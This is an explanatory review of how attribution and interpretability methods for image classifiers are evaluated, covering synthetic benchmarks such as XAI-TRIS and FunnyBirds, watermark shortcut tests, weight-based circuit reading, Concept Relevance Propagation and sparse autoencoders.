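Suppose researchers label an image "yes" if it contains both a circle and a square, and every training image contains either both shapes or neither. The planted rule is AND, but a network that detects only circles or one that follows OR would also label every training image correctly. If the network detects only circles, a faithful attribution map highlights only the circle, and a benchmark based on the planted rule would count that map as wrong. Test images with a single shape would show which rule the network learned.

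*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that correct explanations derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, because many different models can fit the same data. But a method that succeeds on handcrafted models may still fail on trained ones. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh therefore ran every synthetic test at two levels, first with the true function as the model and then with models fitted to noisy samples. Any error at the first level comes from the explanation method. Additional errors at the second level may come from the fitted model, which can learn interactions that the true function lacks. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises benchmarks that define correct explanations independently of the model, and describes deriving them from the model's behaviour instead, by changing parts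 of the image.

The gap between the two rules can be large. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) labels real photographs using ten rules about the objects they contain. "Empty Seat", for example, requires a couch or chair and no person, and "Double Serving" requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. The test images include near misses, which differ from a positive case in one condition, such as an occupied chair. The table shows accuracy averaged over the rules. Balanced accuracy gives positive and negative images equal weight.

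| Input and predictor | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| True list of objects, linear predictor | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| True list of objects, multi-layer network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Photograph, ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 40.5% |

A linear predictor only adds up evidence from separate objects, so it cannot represent a rule such as "either a dog or a car, but not both". It still reached 94% because most negative photographs lack the relevant objects. The ResNet-50 wrongly accepted about 60% of near misses, so its overall accuracy doesn't show that it learned the planted rules. Some of its errors may come from failing to detect an object rather than combining objects wrongly. Near misses also can't expose every shortcut. For example, Steinmann and colleagues note that a network could partly satisfy a rule about people and surfboards by detecting water.

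*LogicCBMs* (2025) describes networks with built-in logic modules and tests them on images whose classes are logical combinations of shapes, such as "a sphere or a cone but not both". On two simpler XOR datasets, the logic the networks learned matched the planted rule. A person can read these networks' rules because of how the networks are designed, so the approach doesn't help with an ordinary classifier.

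A readable rule can also fit a classifier's label without describing how the classifier reached it. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains a classifier's labels for bee photographs with rules written by experts. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hair on those legs. The system chooses the rule that best fits the classifier's label and the outputs of separate concept detectors, allowing for the error rates of the classifier and the detectors. Two classifiers with the same labels and error rates would get the same rule if the detector outputs were also the same, even if one classifier used only colour. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision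 process.

### XAI-TRIS

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, in noisy 64 × 64-pixel images.

| Task | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T added near the top left | L added near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | T scales the background near the top left | L scales the background near the bottom right |
| XOR | T and L both brighter or both darker | One brighter, the other darker |
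| Moved and rotated | T anywhere, at any right-angled rotation | L anywhere, at any right-angled rotation |

Each task had three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained a linear classifier for the linear task, and a multi-layer network and a convolutional network for all four tasks. On XOR, both networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy, while a linear classifier could do no better than chance.

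The researchers then compared sixteen attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and several versions of SHAP, with four baselines that ignore the classifier: two edge filters, random scores and the image itself. Their measures included the share of the total attribution that fell on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to move the attribution to match the shapes.

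No method was best in every case. Most methods did worse with smoothed noise, in which background pixels resemble their neighbours inside the shapes and can act as suppressor variables. With this background, an edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on XOR and on the moved and rotated shapes. The maps for the multi-layer and convolutional networks often differed greatly, even where both networks were accurate.

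These results measure how well a method locates the relevant pixels. The linear, multiplicative and XOR tasks all have the same correct answer, which is the pixels at the two positions where a T or L can appear. In the linear task, one position is always empty, but the missing shape is as informative as the visible one. A method could therefore get a perfect score on all three tasks without distinguishing their rules.

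A simplified XOR classifier shows what the score does not measure. Let $t$ and $l$ be +1 for a brighter shape and −1 for a darker one, and let the output for the second class be $-tl$, which is 1 on an image of that class. Against a baseline of 0, where neither shape is visible, Integrated Gradients gives each shape ½. It would also give each ½ if the classifier averaged two features that were both present, so the map marks the right places but does not reveal that the classifier compares the shapes.

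In the XOR task, neither the brightness of the T nor that of the L predicts the class by itself. Clark and colleagues still count both as important because the label depends on them by construction. Testing each feature's association with the label separately would miss this kind of rule.

Gjølbye and colleagues later used the benchmark to test their method for reducing the credit given to suppressors. It did best on XOR, but edge filters did as well or better on moved and rotated shapes with smoothed noise. They attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines. The edge filters failed in their examples of brain scans, where the artificial lesions were blurrier. They also tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answer on a separate set of images, which users of real classifiers usually cannot do.

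In one of their calculations, a suppressor takes part in an XOR-like rule. The three inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier recovers this product as

$$f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

The new method gives the suppressor $x_3$ a score of zero, although changing $x_3$ alone generally changes $f$.

### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed *FunnyBirds* so that a feature can be removed without leaving a hole in the picture. They built 50 artificial bird species from different combinations of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove the beak, their program redraws the same scene without it. They also removed a random number of parts from the birds in half of the 50,000 training images, so birds without a beak are familiar to the network.

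Training on incomplete birds also plants a rule for every combination of parts. If several species match the visible parts, the training target divides the probability equally among them. Suppose ten species share a beak, five share a tail, and only one has both. (These counts are invented.) With the other three parts removed, an ideal network would give that species these probabilities:

| Visible parts | Matching species | Probability | Natural log |
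|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Beak | 10 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Tail | 5 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Both | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

On the probability scale, the interaction is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.72, which suggests strong synergy. On the log scale it is 0, because the beak always multiplies the probability by five and the tail always multiplies it by ten. So the correct interaction depends on the output scale, even with a planted rule.

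The researchers evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method on 500 test images. Three of their tests are especially relevant here. The first keeps only the parts the explanation marks as important and checks whether the label stays the same. The second removes those parts and checks whether the label changes. The third removes one part at a time and compares the drop in the logit with the part's score. The researchers rescaled the rank correlation from the third test to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. The table uses the usual scale from −1 to 1.

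| Network and method | Same label with marked parts only | New label without marked parts | Correlation of scores with logit drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Integrated Gradients | 92% | 92% | 0.34 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 97% | 93% | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 94% | 88% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 74% | 69% | 0.10 |
| Vision transformer, Integrated Gradients | 86% | 85% | 0.30 |
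| Vision transformer, RISE | 71% | 70% | 0.58 |
| BagNet, its own map | 98% | 91% | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet, its own prototypes | 91% | 92% | −0.52 |

RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the model's output when that mask is applied, and ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing similar patches from training images. The highest correlation was 0.58. Many methods could find parts that mattered but were much worse at ranking them.

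The test itself may partly explain the low correlations. If the beak and tail can replace each other, the single-removal test penalises a map that reasonably gives both high scores. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They also considered it too early to evaluate explanations beyond individual features, since most methods only scored features one at a time.

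The dataset could support such an evaluation. Five parts that are each present or absent give only 32 combinations, so a researcher could draw every version of a bird, record the outputs and calculate all the interactions without masking. These interactions would describe the trained network rather than the rule behind the labels. However, they would apply to cartoon birds with five separate parts, whereas natural objects have features that overlap, vary gradually and are difficult to remove.

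### Do the scores reflect what the network learned?

*Feature salience*, a February 2026 study by Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe, tested whether attribution responds to a shortcut that a network is known to have learned. The researchers trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and in the third it never appeared.

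Two tests confirmed that the first group of networks had learned the shortcut. Their area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.92 when the watermark was informative but fell to 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the second setting scored about 0.89 in both tests.

The researchers then computed maps for every test image with and without a watermark. They divided the average pixel score in the watermark area by the average pixel score in the whole image. This ratio was usually around 1 without a watermark and 2 with one, however they had trained the network. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. The last column shows how adding the watermark changed the ratio after the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark.

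| Method | Watermark visible or not | Watermark informative or balanced in training | Effect of watermark with reversed encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | Higher |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | Lower or no clear change |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | Lower |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | Lower |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | Higher |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% | Higher |
| Image itself | 51% | 0% | Lower |

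The first column pools all three training settings. For networks trained on watermarked images, visibility explained even more, between 61% and 70% for the five attribution methods. The difference between informative and balanced watermarks was statistically significant but tiny. A second experiment, which changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for all methods except deconvolution.

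The researchers conclude that visually prominent features dominate attribution, largely regardless of the model. There is strong evidence that the size of a watermark's attribution score can't show whether the model used the watermark as a shortcut, but the broader conclusion about prominent features is less certain.

The study used absolute scores, which discard the direction of the effect. Watermarks should get positive scores for "dog" in a network that has learned that they indicate dogs, but not consistently in one trained on balanced watermarks. Signed maps might therefore separate the two groups better.

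Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP used a baseline of zero, which also changes from black to white when the colour encoding is reversed. A bright watermark is then close to the baseline and receives less attribution, even if the network uses it in the same way. This is a problem for anyone reading the maps, but it doesn't show that the attributions are independent of the network.

A watermark may also affect a network that never saw one in training. Those networks scored 0.90 on images without watermarks and 0.87 when half the images had one, so some attribution to the watermark may be correct. The researchers compared the scores with how they trained each network, not with how much its output changed when they added the watermark. They had both versions of every image, so they could measure that change next.

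Schwenke and Atzmueller studied logical rules more directly by training networks on symbolic inputs combined with AND, OR and XOR. They included irrelevant inputs to see how each method would score them. Many methods scored these inputs above zero, and none captured all the necessary information in every case. Scores for pairs of inputs distinguished the logical relations better. Symbolic inputs avoid the difficulties of masking and segmenting images, so it is unclear how well this advantage carries over to photographs.

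### A car detector built from parts

A network's weights can show how it combines patterns, without any masking. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in the Inception network that responds to cars. They found units in the layer below that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and looked at the weights from these units to the car detector. A convolutional unit has a separate weight for each position in the small area it covers, so its weights also show how the parts are arranged.

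| Part | Effect near the top of the area | Effect near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Raises the car detector's activity | Lowers it |
| Wheels | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Car body | Raises it less | Raises it more |

An attribution map for a photograph of an ordinary car might highlight the windows and wheels, but it could not show that wheels above the windows would count as evidence against a car, because the photograph contains no such wheels. The weights show this because they also cover arrangements that aren't in the image.

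The weights alone don't settle whether the detector needs both parts. Let $w$ be 1 if windows are visible in the upper half and 0 if not, and let $r$ be the same for wheels in the lower half. A simplified detector is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w + r - b)$$

If $b = 0$, the activity is 0 with neither part visible, 1 with either alone and 2 with both, so the parts add up. If $b = 1$, the activity is 0 unless both are visible, which is an AND. The two detectors differ only in the constant $b$. An OR would need a later step that stops the activity from rising once one part is visible. To identify the rule, one therefore has to know the constants and the usual activity of the part detectors as well as the weights, and then test the detector on images with each part alone.

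### Concept Relevance Propagation

Reading weights by hand is slow, and most units contribute little to any one prediction. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trace which internal units carried the evidence from each region of a particular image. Their method, CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this down to the pixels. In its basic form, unit $i$ receives

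$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is its activity, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the share that unit $j$ has already received.

CRP adds a filter to this backward pass. At a chosen layer, it keeps the share of one channel, such as one that responds to fur, and sets the other channels' shares to zero. The resulting map shows only the evidence that passed through that channel. In the invented example below, the logit for "dog" is 6.

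| Region | Through the "fur" channel | Through the "eye" channel | Ordinary LRP map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Body | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The ordinary map gives the head and body equal scores. CRP shows that the body contributed only through its fur and the head mostly through its eyes.

Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel responds to by collecting the images in which it contributed most to a prediction. Researchers more often choose the images that activate a channel most strongly, but a channel can be very active without affecting the output. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. CRP also identified channels for dots on the torso and stripes on the wings, and the dotted texture contributed most to the prediction.

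The method can also trace a channel back to channels in earlier layers. When a VGG-16 network predicted "bee eater", a colourful bird, one important channel responded to animals on branches. Its evidence came partly from earlier channels for horizontal wood and partly from ones for colourful feathers.

This breakdown has the same limit as an attribution map. CRP divides the contribution of the "animal on branch" channel between wood and feathers, but the shares don't show whether the channel needs both or would respond to either. The channel names are also interpretations, which Achtibat and colleagues say they based on their own understanding of the example images. A channel called "black eyes" might respond to any small dark circle.

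### Switching units off

Intervening on a unit can test whether it matters, just as hiding a region tests a feature. Achtibat and colleagues use CRP to find channels that respond to a suspected shortcut, then suppress the most important ones to see how much the prediction depends on them. If setting the pneumothorax detector's "chest drain" channel to zero lowers the detector's output, the channel contributed to the diagnosis on that X-ray.

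If switching off a channel that responds to drains leaves the output unchanged, the drain may still matter, because another channel can carry the same information. If either of two channels is enough, the effect appears only when both are switched off, as with two regions under an OR rule. But there may be a third channel, and a large network has far too many groups of channels to test them all. Setting a channel to zero can also create a pattern of activity that never occurs on real images, much as a black patch does in the input.

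A unit may also respond to more than one concept. Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car detector, the network spread the information about cars over several units that mainly responded to dogs, rather than keeping it in one car unit. Switching off one of these units could therefore affect both classes, so a drop in the "car" logit would not show that the network treats dog features as evidence for cars.

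Sparse autoencoders try to separate such mixed meanings. They describe a layer's activity $a$ as a combination of learned patterns $d_k$, of which only a few are active on any one image:

$$a \approx c + \sum_k z_k d_k, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \Big\lVert a - c - \sum_k z_k d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The constant $c$ is an offset, and $z_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$. The first term of the minimised expression keeps the description accurate, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. There are usually many more patterns than units, so "car" and "dog" can have separate patterns even if they share units.

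To test causation, a researcher sets the strength of one pattern to zero, converts the description back into unit activity and runs the rest of the network. Measuring the interaction between two patterns takes four outputs: one with both patterns present, one with each removed separately and one with both removed. The conversion is never exact, so the run with both patterns present should also use the reconstructed activity, or the missing remainder should be added back in each run. The patterns also depend on how many the autoencoder may use and how strongly its training favours short descriptions. A larger autoencoder might split "chest drain" into separate patterns for straight and curved tubes, and removing only one of them could leave the diagnosis unchanged.
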